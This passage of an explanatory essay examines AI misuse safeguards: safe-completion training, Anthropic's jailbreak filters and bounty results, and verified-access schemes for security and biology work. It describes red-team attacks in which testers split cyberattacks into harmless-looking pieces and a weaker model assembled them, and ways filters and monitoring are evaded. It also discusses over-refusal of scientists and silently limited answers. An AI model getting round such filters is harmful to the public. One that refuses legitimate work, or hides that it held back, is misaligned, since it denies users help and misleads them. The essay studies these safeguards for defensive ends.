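OpenAI still uses safe completions. The GPT-6 Astra system card has a chapter on the method, with separate tests for users under 18 and for agents. For agents, OpenAI grades the model's actions as well as its final message. The company has also trained Astra to be more cautious about dual-use requests from users it has flagged as a possible risk. The model's responses therefore again depend partly on information about the user, but that information comes from more than the wording of one request.

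The card's main measure, the "safe completion rate", is the share of replies that don't violate OpenAI's policies. A flat refusal counts as a safe completion, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. Only the separate results on over-refusal show whether users get any help.

Anthropic had moved in a similar direction before GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues note that in training Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, the company preferred replies that were both helpful and within its policy. Other researchers want to keep the refusal and improve what comes with it. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts the model's internal activity as it writes, so that the model still refuses the same requests but explains why and offers alternatives. That would help people who can do their task another way, but not those who need part of the answer.

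### When safe pieces add up

Critics of partial answers can object that several safe pieces may add up to something dangerous. Anthropic reports a test in which outside testers tried, over ten sessions, to assemble working cyberattacks from material that Fable 5.1 would provide. They withheld the target and the goal and asked only for harmless-looking pieces, such as small general-purpose programs. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the goal.

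Six of the ten sessions produced no working attack. In the other four, the testers succeeded only with help from a second, weaker model. In three of these, the weaker model assembled the attack from general, defensive or educational material that Fable 5.1 had written. In the fourth, the weaker model wrote the part that aimed the attack. Fable 5.1 wrote some of the components in separate conversations and ran the script that combined them.

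Anthropic replies that these attacks took a lot of manual work and that the second model supplied the critical steps. It expects weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1's help. If that prediction is right, the pieces Fable 5.1 supplied added little danger, but the four successes show that splitting up a task can work.

Going back to flat refusals would not prevent this, however. Most of the pieces were things a model should give to anyone, and a model that refused them would be useless to programmers. The danger is visible only in the requests as a whole. OpenAI has a system that collects warning signs of self-harm and violence across a user's conversations. The same approach could work for cyberattacks, although it would miss a user who spreads the requests over several accounts or several companies' models.

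A single partial answer can also go too far. When Anthropic tested the models without the claude.ai instructions, Fable 5.1 helped with more harmful requests than Opus 5, and most of the difference came from questions about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 typically refused the explicit request but then gave related practical detail. In one case it would not name a dose to inject but described how to make the injection safer.

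People could reasonably disagree about whether that is a failure. Anthropic graded these replies strictly and notes that many of them discouraged drug use. Someone who works with drug users might consider safer injection advice the right partial answer, since the person may well inject anyway. Part of the 5.33% in Anthropic's results therefore reflects a disagreement about where the safe part of an answer ends.

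### Answers that hide what they leave out

The other main objection is that a vague answer may conceal that the model withheld something. A user who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere. A nurse who gets a general reply about a drug may believe there is nothing more to know, which could be more dangerous than a refusal.

Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 in June 2026 made this a practical question. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, Anthropic announced that a weaker model, Opus 4.8, would answer requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as requests made for distillation, which means using a model's answers to train another model. It promised to tell users whenever this happened. But the system card also described safeguards that worked silently. Under the heading "If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know", Willison (2026) quotes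 the passage in which Anthropic says it limits the model's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models.

Hiding a model's limits makes them harder for determined users to get around, because they can't see where the limits are or which wording failed, but it also harms honest users. An engineer who gets poor code can't tell whether the model is holding back or has reached the limit of its ability, and may waste days trying to find out. Once users know that hidden limits exist, they also have a reason to distrust good answers.

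Safe-completion training does not require this kind of concealment. Yuan and colleagues count openness about a refusal as a form of helpfulness, so the reward encourages it. But openness is only one part of a single helpfulness score, and they don't report how often their models admit to leaving something out. A developer could measure that separately and reward it.

In many cases, admitting the omission would barely reduce safety. GPT-5's reply about fireworks begins by listing what it will not provide, and a bomb-maker learns nothing from that list because every item on it was in the request.

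## Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks

A partial answer depends on the model's own judgment, which a jailbreak can distort. A filter can block an exchange whatever the model has decided, so it gives the developer a second chance to stop a harmful answer. Anthropic has published error rates for several versions of one filter, so we can see how each change affected its ability to stop jailbreaks and how often it wrongly blocked honest users.

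*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) described the first version of the filters, which was meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its main target was the universal jailbreak, a trick that works on almost all questions and so leaves the model effectively without safeguards. Someone without scientific training would need detailed, correct answers at nearly every step of making one of these weapons, and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one, so a trick that works on only one question would give them little help.

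### From a written list to a filter

The "constitution" lists in ordinary language which kinds of content the filter should allow and which it should block. For chemical weapons, the allowed kinds include explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medicines, and the blocked kinds include methods for purifying restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues consider the list of allowed content essential for limiting over-refusal. Without it, a filter could easily learn to treat any chemistry as a sign of danger.

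Anthropic turns the list into training examples in several steps:

1. A model without safety training writes requests that cover both lists, and then answers them.
2. Another model removes any examples in which the first one refused by mistake.
3. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. A model invents further attacks from descriptions of existing ones.
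5. Anthropic adds harmless requests from outside contractors.

If a new danger appears, the company can edit the list and generate new examples, which is much faster than collecting real ones.

Anthropic uses these examples to train two language models as filters, one for requests and one for answers. After each token (a word or part of a word) the chatbot writes, the answer filter estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the filter stops the answer. A filter that waited for the whole answer would have more text to judge, but the delay would annoy users.

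An unfinished answer is hard to judge because harmful answers often begin harmlessly. A single high estimate of harm also stops the answer permanently, even if the next sentence would have shown that nothing was wrong. Sharma and colleagues therefore score each estimate separately early in training, which helps the filter learn steadily. They then gradually switch to scoring the highest estimate so far, because that determines whether a real user gets an answer.

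### A prototype that refused 44% of traffic

Anthropic set the thresholds of its first prototype to resist attack above all else. It then invited 405 people to attack the prototype, and about 183 took an active part. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which meant a single method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions.

Nobody managed it in more than 3,000 hours of work, which Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs. None of the 113 reports that testers submitted answered all ten questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The most successful tester answered six questions in full detail across all of their reports.

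But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on claude.ai. The test showed that a filter could withstand skilled attackers, but it didn't show that a model protected this way would be usable. If a safety switch kept a lathe from starting nearly half the time, the lathe would have fewer accidents, but its owner would soon look for a way around the switch.

It also exposed a fault outside the filter itself. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic found that its software kept sending text to the user, up to 128 tokens, after the output filter had flagged the answer. A badly wired door switch has the same weakness, because it can detect that the door is open without stopping the spindle.

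Sharma and colleagues estimated what their results would mean for a malicious user with a long project. They assumed that the user has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, like their best tester, and otherwise gets partial information. The chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps of a project would then be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They offer this only as an illustration, and the figure is probably too low because the calculation treats the steps as independent. Someone whose method works on the first step has a better than average chance on the second, which is why universal jailbreaks are dangerous.

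### The revised filter

To reduce false alarms, Anthropic expanded the list of allowed content, changed the thresholds and generated more varied examples. It also built the filters from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to reduce computation. It then tested the new filters on thousands of artificial jailbreak attempts, including kinds that were not in their training data.

| | Without filters | With revised filters |
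|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts that succeeded | 86% | 4.4% |
| Added refusals on claude.ai | – | 0.38 percentage points |
| Added computing cost | – | 23.7% |

The drop in successful jailbreaks is large and hard to dismiss, though a fixed set of artificial attacks is an easier test than a person who adapts. The refusal figure is less certain because it represents only about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's public summary, reports that the increase was not statistically significant.

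The refusal rate also fell from 44% partly because the revised filters covered only chemical weapons, while the prototype covered all four kinds. When Sharma and colleagues used the improved methods on the broader list, the filters refused about 1.74% of traffic. That rate is roughly 25 times lower than the prototype's, but more than four times the 0.38 points that most summaries repeat.

Sharma and colleagues also report that the increase in false alarms was more noticeable for chemistry questions, so chemists fared worse than the average suggests. One would expect a filter against chemical weapons to make its mistakes there.

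### The public challenge

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to break the filters. The test had eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons, and participants had to pass each one to reach the next. Almost 14,000 people tried, but Anthropic's main figures count only the 339 who passed at least one question. Those 339 spent an estimated 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

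Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and that another's was a borderline case. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

Anthropic argues that the contest was easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real weapon-maker would have to follow the instructions to find out. The company also left the filters unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have fixed a weakness as soon as it noticed one. Both points are fair, but a hostile government or a well-funded group could spend much longer than a week and would keep its discovery secret.

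In any case, the 3,700 hours measure the cost of finding a jailbreak and not the much lower cost of copying one.

### A cheap check before a costly one

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a successor. One weakness of the old design was that its output filter checked answers without the request, and some answers look harmful only alongside the request. The new system uses an "exchange" filter, which checks the two together. This worked better but used about 50% more computing than the old pair of filters.

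To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues used two stages, as Claude Code's auto mode does. A filter that needs little computation checks all traffic, and one that needs more checks only what the first has flagged, so a mistaken flag from the first filter leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

In the final version, the first stage is a *probe* that uses the language model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it writes. The probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, and a high total suggests that the exchange is harmful. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. In Cunningham and colleagues' example, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running even the 4-billion-parameter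 version as a filter. The system also averages the probe's score over recent tokens so that one alarming word doesn't trigger it.

When the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to the second filter. The final decision combines both scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the filter. The probe's score is included because the probe and the filter are less likely to make similar mistakes than two ordinary filters are, which reduces the risk of common-cause failure.

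Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, in which engineers record what a new system would do before they rely on it. Out of every 10,000 requests, the probe sent about 550 to the second stage, and the system flagged five. The system therefore cleared more than 99% of the first stage's alarms without the user needing to know about them.

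Cunningham and colleagues also paid testers to look for jailbreaks in each design, and counted a jailbreak as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Share of traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 0.073% | 1.9 |
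| One filter for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 0.9 |
| Two filters in stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.9 |
| Probe, then filter | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.5 |

### How much better is the successor?

The clearest gain is the saving in computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds only about 1% to the computing needed to run a model, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 filters. This matters for safety as well as profit. Unlike a slow machine guard, which burdens the worker, a slow filter largely burdens the developer, who can decide to leave it off some models, removing the safeguard without any action by a user.

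Most of the drop in refusals since 2025 seems to have come before the new architecture, perhaps from better training data or less sensitive thresholds. Anthropic announced an 87% drop, from 0.38% of traffic in 2025 to 0.05% with the new system. But the table shows that a rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%, and the new system's rate is 32% lower than that. The new system also refuses slightly more than the two intermediate designs.

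In an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious jailbreak of the final system, and it was not universal. They had found 13 serious jailbreaks of the old design in 695,000 attempts. With so few jailbreaks, the difference could be due to chance. If the two designs were equally easy to break, a result at least this favourable to the new one would still occur about 15% of the time. The three newer designs together had eight serious jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, and chance would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. The newer designs are therefore probably harder to break, but there is little evidence that the final one is the best of them. The comparisons are also less reliable because the testers faced different models and, for some designs, different questions and rewards.

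Paid testers in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the system with two filters in stages. According to a footnote in the paper, expert testers outside the programme then found several, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty testers also found none for the final system, but that doesn't show how it would do against the experts.

A jailbreak that gets past a filter can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions using each of two jailbreaks. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. This would most hinder an attacker who can't recognise a wrong answer. However, the difference between the two jailbreaks suggests that somebody could find a third that reduces accuracy less.

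### Most blocks are false alarms

As with Claude Code's classifier, most of a filter's blocks can be mistaken when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous and the filter catches 95% of dangerous requests. If it also wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, it blocks about 51 requests in every 10,000, and only about one of them is dangerous. If it wrongly flags 0.05%, it blocks about six, and still only about one is dangerous.

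In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are dangerous, *c* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags, the share of blocks that are right is

*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Catching more dangerous requests hardly changes this result. In the second example, increasing *c* from 95% to 100% raises the share of correct blocks from 16% to 17%. Reducing false alarms has a much larger effect, but for half the blocks to be correct, *f* would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one false alarm per 10,500 harmless requests.

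The share of blocks that are correct also depends heavily on *p*, the share of requests that are dangerous, which nobody outside the company can observe. If the filter blocks 0.05% of harmless requests (*f*), about two thirds of blocks are correct when one request in 1,000 is dangerous, but only about one in 50 when one request in 100,000 is. Anthropic's measured 0.05% is the share of all traffic that the filter flagged, including correct blocks, so it doesn't show how many blocks were correct.

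Five needless blocks may be acceptable to stop one person who wants to make a nerve agent, but the blocks are not spread evenly among users. Suppose questions about biology and chemistry make up 1% of traffic and draw all the false alarms. An average false-alarm rate of 0.05% then becomes 5% for those questions, and a biologist who asks 40 of them a day is needlessly blocked about twice a day, while most other users never are.

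Real filters seem to make more mistakes on scientific requests. The 2025 filters made more mistakes on chemistry, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external filters did. A developer that looks only at its average refusal rate could conclude that the problem is solved while its scientific users are looking for workarounds.

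### Tightening and loosening in 2026

Anthropic had to both tighten and loosen its filters in the summer of 2026, after it launched Claude Fable 5. The United States imposed export controls in response to a jailbreak. The model returned at the start of July with a new filter that blocked that technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

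This 99% is not comparable with the 95% from 2025. Anthropic built the new filter to stop a technique it already knew, whereas the earlier test included attacks that were new to the filters. The new filter could be excellent against that technique and only ordinary against others.

Complaints followed within days. Antipov (2026), *Ждали прорыва — получили цензуру* ("They expected a breakthrough and got censorship"), reported on the Russian site SecurityLab that the updated model was blocking programmers' requests that posed no real threat. We can't tell from complaints in the press how common the problem is, but such complaints are to be expected when a company quickly strengthens a filter after a public failure.

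In August, Anthropic loosened the biology filter to reduce false alarms. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the change cut biology blocks by about 85%, while work such as virology and toxicology remained off limits. If the old filter made 51 blocks per 10,000 requests, as in the first example above, an 85% cut would leave about eight. As long as the one correct block was among those eight, the change would have spared honest biologists many wrongful blocks without reducing safety.

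A cut that large suggests that many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. But biologists can't tell from it how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes, and it doesn't help virologists, who would need an exemption for vetted users.

### After a blocked attempt

Blocking a message barely hinders an attacker who can immediately send another. The filters' value therefore depends partly on what the developer does next. The developer could warn the user, slow the account down, suspend it, or have someone examine the conversations.

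In its account of the public challenge, Anthropic says that outside a contest it could watch for users who repeatedly set off the filters, investigate them, and update the filters if those users had found a weakness. It presents this as a possibility and gives no figures on how often it happens. Nobody seems to have published data on whether warnings or suspensions stop people from trying again.

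The bounty results allow a rough estimate of how much account suspensions could hinder attackers. Testers of the final system made about 114 attempts an hour. At that rate, the one serious jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find, may have required about 3,400 attempts. If the filter had caught nine in ten of these, and Anthropic had closed an account after every 20 blocks, the search would have used up about 150 accounts. Opening that many would be hard if each required a phone number or a payment card, but fairly easy if an email address were enough.

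Under the same rule, the honest biologist with two needless blocks a day would lose their account in ten working days. False alarms don't fall on users at random, so repeated blocks are no better evidence of bad intent than a single block. Anthropic's bounty programme counted people as active attackers once they had made 15 requests and triggered three blocks, and a toxicologist could do both in a morning of ordinary work. A person should therefore review the conversations before the company suspends anyone, which is practical only if the filter makes few mistakes.

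Delays have a similar drawback. When someone forces an electromagnetic lock, there is clear evidence of what they did before the ten-minute wait begins. A filter's alarm is weaker evidence, and making honest users wait after every false alarm would give them a new reason to look for a way round the filter.

Suspensions also do little about people who copy a jailbreak, because they make no failed attempts and a good method never triggers the filter. Quick repairs hinder them more, and once Anthropic has identified a method, it can update the filter for every user at the same time, as it did for Fable 5. No machine manufacturer can replace the door switches in all its customers' factories overnight, and Anthropic's advantage here partly makes up for how fast a jailbreak can spread. But Anthropic has to learn about the method first, and an attacker who wants to keep using it will avoid drawing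 attention to it.

### The release pause of November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the danger of misuse depends on what safeguards developers build and how they test them. Anthropic applied that argument to its own products by pausing the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, one of the voluntary steps listed with the essay. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company wanted safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development. AppleInsider's *Anthropic pauses advanced AI model release to enhance safety & security* (2026) said the aim was to make the models harder to misuse.

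In the same essay, Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model, the first large stage of building it, by at least six weeks. As Lotz (2026) explained in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the delay was mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment, and no security incident had prompted it. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as willing to extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory. This delay is separate from the release pause, which keeps models from the public until the filters are ready for them.

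The company also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Some of them may be working on the filters that Anthropic needs before it ends the pause.

Bayer restarted its methomyl unit before engineers had finished checking the controls. Anthropic is also under commercial pressure, but it is holding back its next model until its filters are good enough. Investors did not punish it at first. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares jumped on the news. But a pause becomes more expensive with every model a competitor releases, and because this pause is voluntary, Anthropic can decide for itself when the filters are good enough.

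That decision needs more than a target for blocked jailbreaks, which would be easy to meet by refusing too many requests. The 2025 prototype resisted thousands of hours of attack this way, refusing almost half of all requests. A better test would also limit false alarms among biologists, chemists and programmers, who get most of them. It would include attacks by experts like those who broke the two-filter system after the bounty hunters had failed.

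## Verified access to restricted model abilities

Even a perfect filter can't distinguish between two people who send the same words. A security tester hired to break into a company's server and a criminal who wants to rob the company may both ask a model for a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. A developer that looks only at the text must help both or refuse both, because a partial answer would leave out what the tester needs.

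OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives a more routine example, "find vulnerabilities in my code". The request could come from a programmer who wants to fix the flaws or from someone who wants to exploit them.

OpenAI and Anthropic now offer verified access, where users get fewer refusals if they prove who they are and what they do. Both companies have a scheme for security work, and OpenAI also has several for biology.

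### Security work blocked by default

Anthropic acknowledges in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its generally available models block most cybersecurity work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from all the leading models.

In September 2026, a filter stopped a German security blogger in the middle of a coding session, and a weaker model took over. Van de Meer (2026) explains in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* that the filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. He applied for verified access the same day. A researcher at the security site AppSec Santa (2026) was also blocked one morning and had Anthropic's approval by the afternoon. Someone who can get permission that quickly has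 little reason to look for a jailbreak.

### Who qualifies for security access

OpenAI began its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 and now runs it under the name Daybreak. Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program in October. In early December 2026, the two schemes had five tiers between them:

| Tier | Who can apply | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defence, such as analysing malware and checking repairs |
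| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests and advanced research on flaws |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Defence, including checking whether a flaw is real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Tests of critical systems, such as power grids |

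An individual who applies to OpenAI for verified access must be at least 18, pay for a plan and prove their identity. They also need a hardware security key, a small sign-in device with a secret code that nobody can copy. Organisations describe their security work and go through a separate review.

Individuals applying to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* submit a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations also give their registration number and confirm that they follow certain security rules. Red Team Access requires stronger evidence. For example, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must be at least a year old, employ two certified testers and show a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic reviews applications for the highest tier together with the US government.

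### What approval unlocks

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measures how much difference approval makes on a set of advanced requests, such as linking several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only in the Red tier, completed 95.0%.

Blue access made almost no difference on this test because it removed only the filters around the model, and the model's own training still made it refuse. OpenAI had to train a different model to avoid those refusals. The test covers only advanced requests, so Blue may help much more with everyday defence, but OpenAI gives no figure for that.

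According to OpenAI, Blue users get fewer refusals than the public from GPT-6 Sol, but they need Red access to get fewer from the newer GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Cyber, the most specialised model, requires a further approval. OpenAI released it to a small number of customers in November (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*).

Some requests remain off limits in every tier. Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Both companies also warn that approved users will sometimes be blocked by mistake.

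The limits are less clear for techniques that both security testers and attackers use. When OpenAI described verified access to GPT-5.5, it listed credential theft among the things its safeguards would still block. But its August announcement shows GPT-5.6-Cyber answering a request for a program that gets around a Mac's password store and decrypts a browser's cookies. A tester may need such a program to show a client what an intruder could take, but a thief could use it to get into someone's accounts.

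### Access for biologists

OpenAI's biology schemes are mostly for organisations. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers vetted organisations the company's general models for legitimate life-science work, and asks for details about the organisations and their plans. A separate scheme gives select institutions a less restricted service after OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial projects.

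The company also has a specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), an organisation that uses it must work on improving human health, do legitimate research and have strong security and governance. At first only selected business customers could use the model, but on 11 September it opened to eligible organisations worldwide, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* says the company also offers the model to vetted developers and government partners who work on defence against biological threats.

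Checking an applicant's institution works better in biology than in security. A virologist who handles dangerous viruses usually works in a laboratory with a safety officer and an employer who can vouch for them, while a skilled security researcher may work alone at home. But OpenAI does not seem to have published how often its biology models refuse approved users, so a virologist can't tell in advance how much applying for access would help. Anthropic's security programme would not help a virologist, because it leaves the company's biology filters in place.

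### How close this comes to a set-up mode

Verified access has much the same purpose as a machine's set-up mode, and some of the same parts.

On many machines, a technician needs a key to select set-up mode. OpenAI's hardware key serves part of the same purpose by tying the account to whoever holds the device. Codex, OpenAI's coding app, also has a switch that stays off until an approved user turns it on. Anthropic's larger customers assign access to particular roles or workspaces, but access turns on automatically for individuals and Team plan users and applies to all their work.

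Access should be granted to named people. Both companies identify individuals who apply for themselves, but when an organisation applies, its administrator largely decides which colleagues get access. Anthropic limits Red Team Access to members of the team named in the application, but Defense Access covers every user on a Team plan, including people who have nothing to do with security.

Verified access limits the task much less than set-up mode, in which the machine itself enforces a low speed. OpenAI allows work only on systems that the user owns or has permission to test, and Anthropic requires in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance. Both rules rely on promises, because the model can't verify who owns a server that an approved tester wants help breaking into. OpenAI recommends that customers list the permitted systems and actions in their settings,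 which would enforce a limit, but the customer writes the list. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. That should keep the model from accidentally entering someone else's system, but it won't stop a user who includes systems they have no permission to test.

The companies mainly use monitoring in place of the refusal. Anthropic requires most members to let it keep their data, and by default its staff can review conversations that its software flags. *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), from the French trade publication LeMagIT, describes this as a trade in which specialists accept closer surveillance in exchange for fewer filters. Some large customers are exempt from data storage and can still join, so the company is less able to investigate what they do. Monitoring is also slower than a machine's enabling device, which stops the movement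 as soon as the operator lets go. A reviewer who reads a flagged conversation the next morning may be too late to prevent an attack.

The biggest gap is in restoring restrictions after a job, since neither company seems to tie access to the job's length. OpenAI's switch is off by default, but the user decides when to turn it off again. The German machine operators often left a safeguard defeated after the task was done, and there is little reason to expect security testers to behave differently. A plant's written permission for an override expires at a set time. Developers could copy this quite easily, because a contract for a break-in test normally names the systems and the dates. The tester could submit both, and access would end with the contract.

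### Published results

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published how many people have applied, how many it approved or how many approved users later misused their access, so outsiders cannot tell whether the vetting works.

The clearest enrolment figures come from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's earlier scheme for organisations that maintain important software. About 50 partners had access to the restricted model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Anthropic invited about 150 more in June. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first partners found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. This is good evidence that the model is useful to defenders but little evidence about verification, since Anthropic chose these partners itself and they would presumably have found the same flaws if the model had been open to everyone.

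OpenAI quotes the technology chief of SpecterOps, a security firm and customer, as saying that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish some work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI picked the quotation, and fewer refusals may explain only part of the gain because the newer model was also more capable.

OpenAI reported that it has also given the American and British government institutes that test AI models access to GPT-5.4-Cyber so that they could examine its abilities and safeguards. Such tests can show what an approved user could do with the model, but not who gets approved.

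Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access within two days and for Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has made the wait for Red Team Access longer. It sets no target for the highest tier. OpenAI doesn't promise a response time.

### Honest users who fail the check

On OpenAI's user forum, people describe being denied access without learning why. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, an applicant passed the identity check run by Persona, an outside company, but OpenAI still denied access. Support staff replied that they couldn't explain or change the result, and that there were no retries or appeals. OpenAI's current rules allow another attempt in some cases, but staff still can't overrule a decision.

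Approved users can lose access too. One wrote in *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification* that OpenAI removed their access in July because a paid plan had lapsed, and that they then couldn't get verified again. Another, approved since April, wrote in *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification* that their work account could not meet the new sign-in rules, so they opened a personal account as OpenAI suggested, passed the identity check and were rejected. OpenAI has also admitted withdrawing access from some Blue users because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to apply again, but did not guarantee approval.

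People rarely post on a help forum when verification works, so these posts don't show how common the failures are. They do show that a user can try the approved route and still be blocked. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, an applicant in Saudi Arabia who had tried about ten times asked whether anyone had bypassed the verification. The applicant may well have been honest, since a factory worker whose machine's set-up mode doesn't work will also ask how to bypass the interlock.

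### Stolen accounts and dishonest members

Verified access gives people a reason to steal, borrow or buy an approved account. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid members to share access. OpenAI's hardware keys make theft difficult, and its customers for GPT-6 Cyber must also register the internet addresses they connect from. Anthropic makes organisations replace their software's access codes for the model at least every seven days, and it will tighten the rules for Defense Access further from 15 December 2026. But no sign-in rule can stop an approved person from lending out their key or misusing the model themselves.

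A rough calculation shows how much vetting matters. Suppose 10,000 people each send one advanced request, 100 of them mean harm, and everyone applies for access. Suppose also that vetting admits 90% of the honest applicants and 5% of the malicious ones. The approved users' model completes 95% of requests and the ordinary model completes 1.5%, the rates found in OpenAI's test.

| Who gets the less restricted model | Honest requests completed | Malicious requests completed |
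|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 149 | 1.5 |
| Everybody | 9,405 | 95 |
| Approved users only | 8,479 | 6 |

Vetting prevents most of the harm that open access would cause and keeps about 90% of the benefit. But it allows four times as many malicious requests to succeed as refusing nearly everyone would. If vetting admitted 20% of malicious applicants instead of 5%, about 20 of their requests would succeed. These admission rates are invented, and the real ones would be the most useful figures the companies could publish.

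OpenAI says in the Japanese version of its application form, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, that it doesn't expect the checks to prevent all misuse, but that they should greatly reduce the risk when combined with other protections. Approved users have also given a name that the company or the police can investigate. This should be a stronger deterrent for an employee with a career to lose than for someone who applied with a forged passport.

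### Independent and foreign researchers

Individuals can't normally apply for Daybreak Red or for either of Anthropic's upper tiers, however skilled they are. This excludes independent researchers from the tools that would help most with writing exploits, and they often need an exploit to convince a software company that a flaw is real. Anthropic partly addresses this problem by letting independent researchers apply for Defense Access, which covers checking flaws.

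Access also depends on where the applicant is. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, which may be why the applicant in Saudi Arabia kept failing. The list of supported countries that applicant relied on was for a different service. A foreign power company that wants Anthropic's highest tier has to accept that the US government will take part in the review.

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services, in the United States and abroad. That will help a hospital that can't afford the model, but not a researcher whose country or documents OpenAI doesn't accept.

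### Companies as gatekeepers

Under these rules, two private companies decide who may use some of the strongest tools in computer security. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but neither company describes a way to appeal to anyone outside the company.

The companies can reply that somebody has to decide, and that the practical alternative is to keep these models from everyone. OpenAI's behaviour supports this. It restricted its cyber model after "dissing Anthropic" for doing the same, according to a TechCrunch headline quoted by AppSec Santa. AppSec Santa takes the change as a sign that the industry has stopped arguing about the problem, though the two competitors may also be copying each other's mistakes.

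Keeping the reasons for a rejection secret also has a justification, because an attacker who learned them could fix the next application. But honest applicants need the same information. An outside reviewer could help them without helping attackers by reading the file and correcting mistakes while keeping the tests secret. In a chemical plant, someone other than the operator also decides whether to allow an override, but the operator can ask that person why.

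## Refusals in models whose weights can be downloaded

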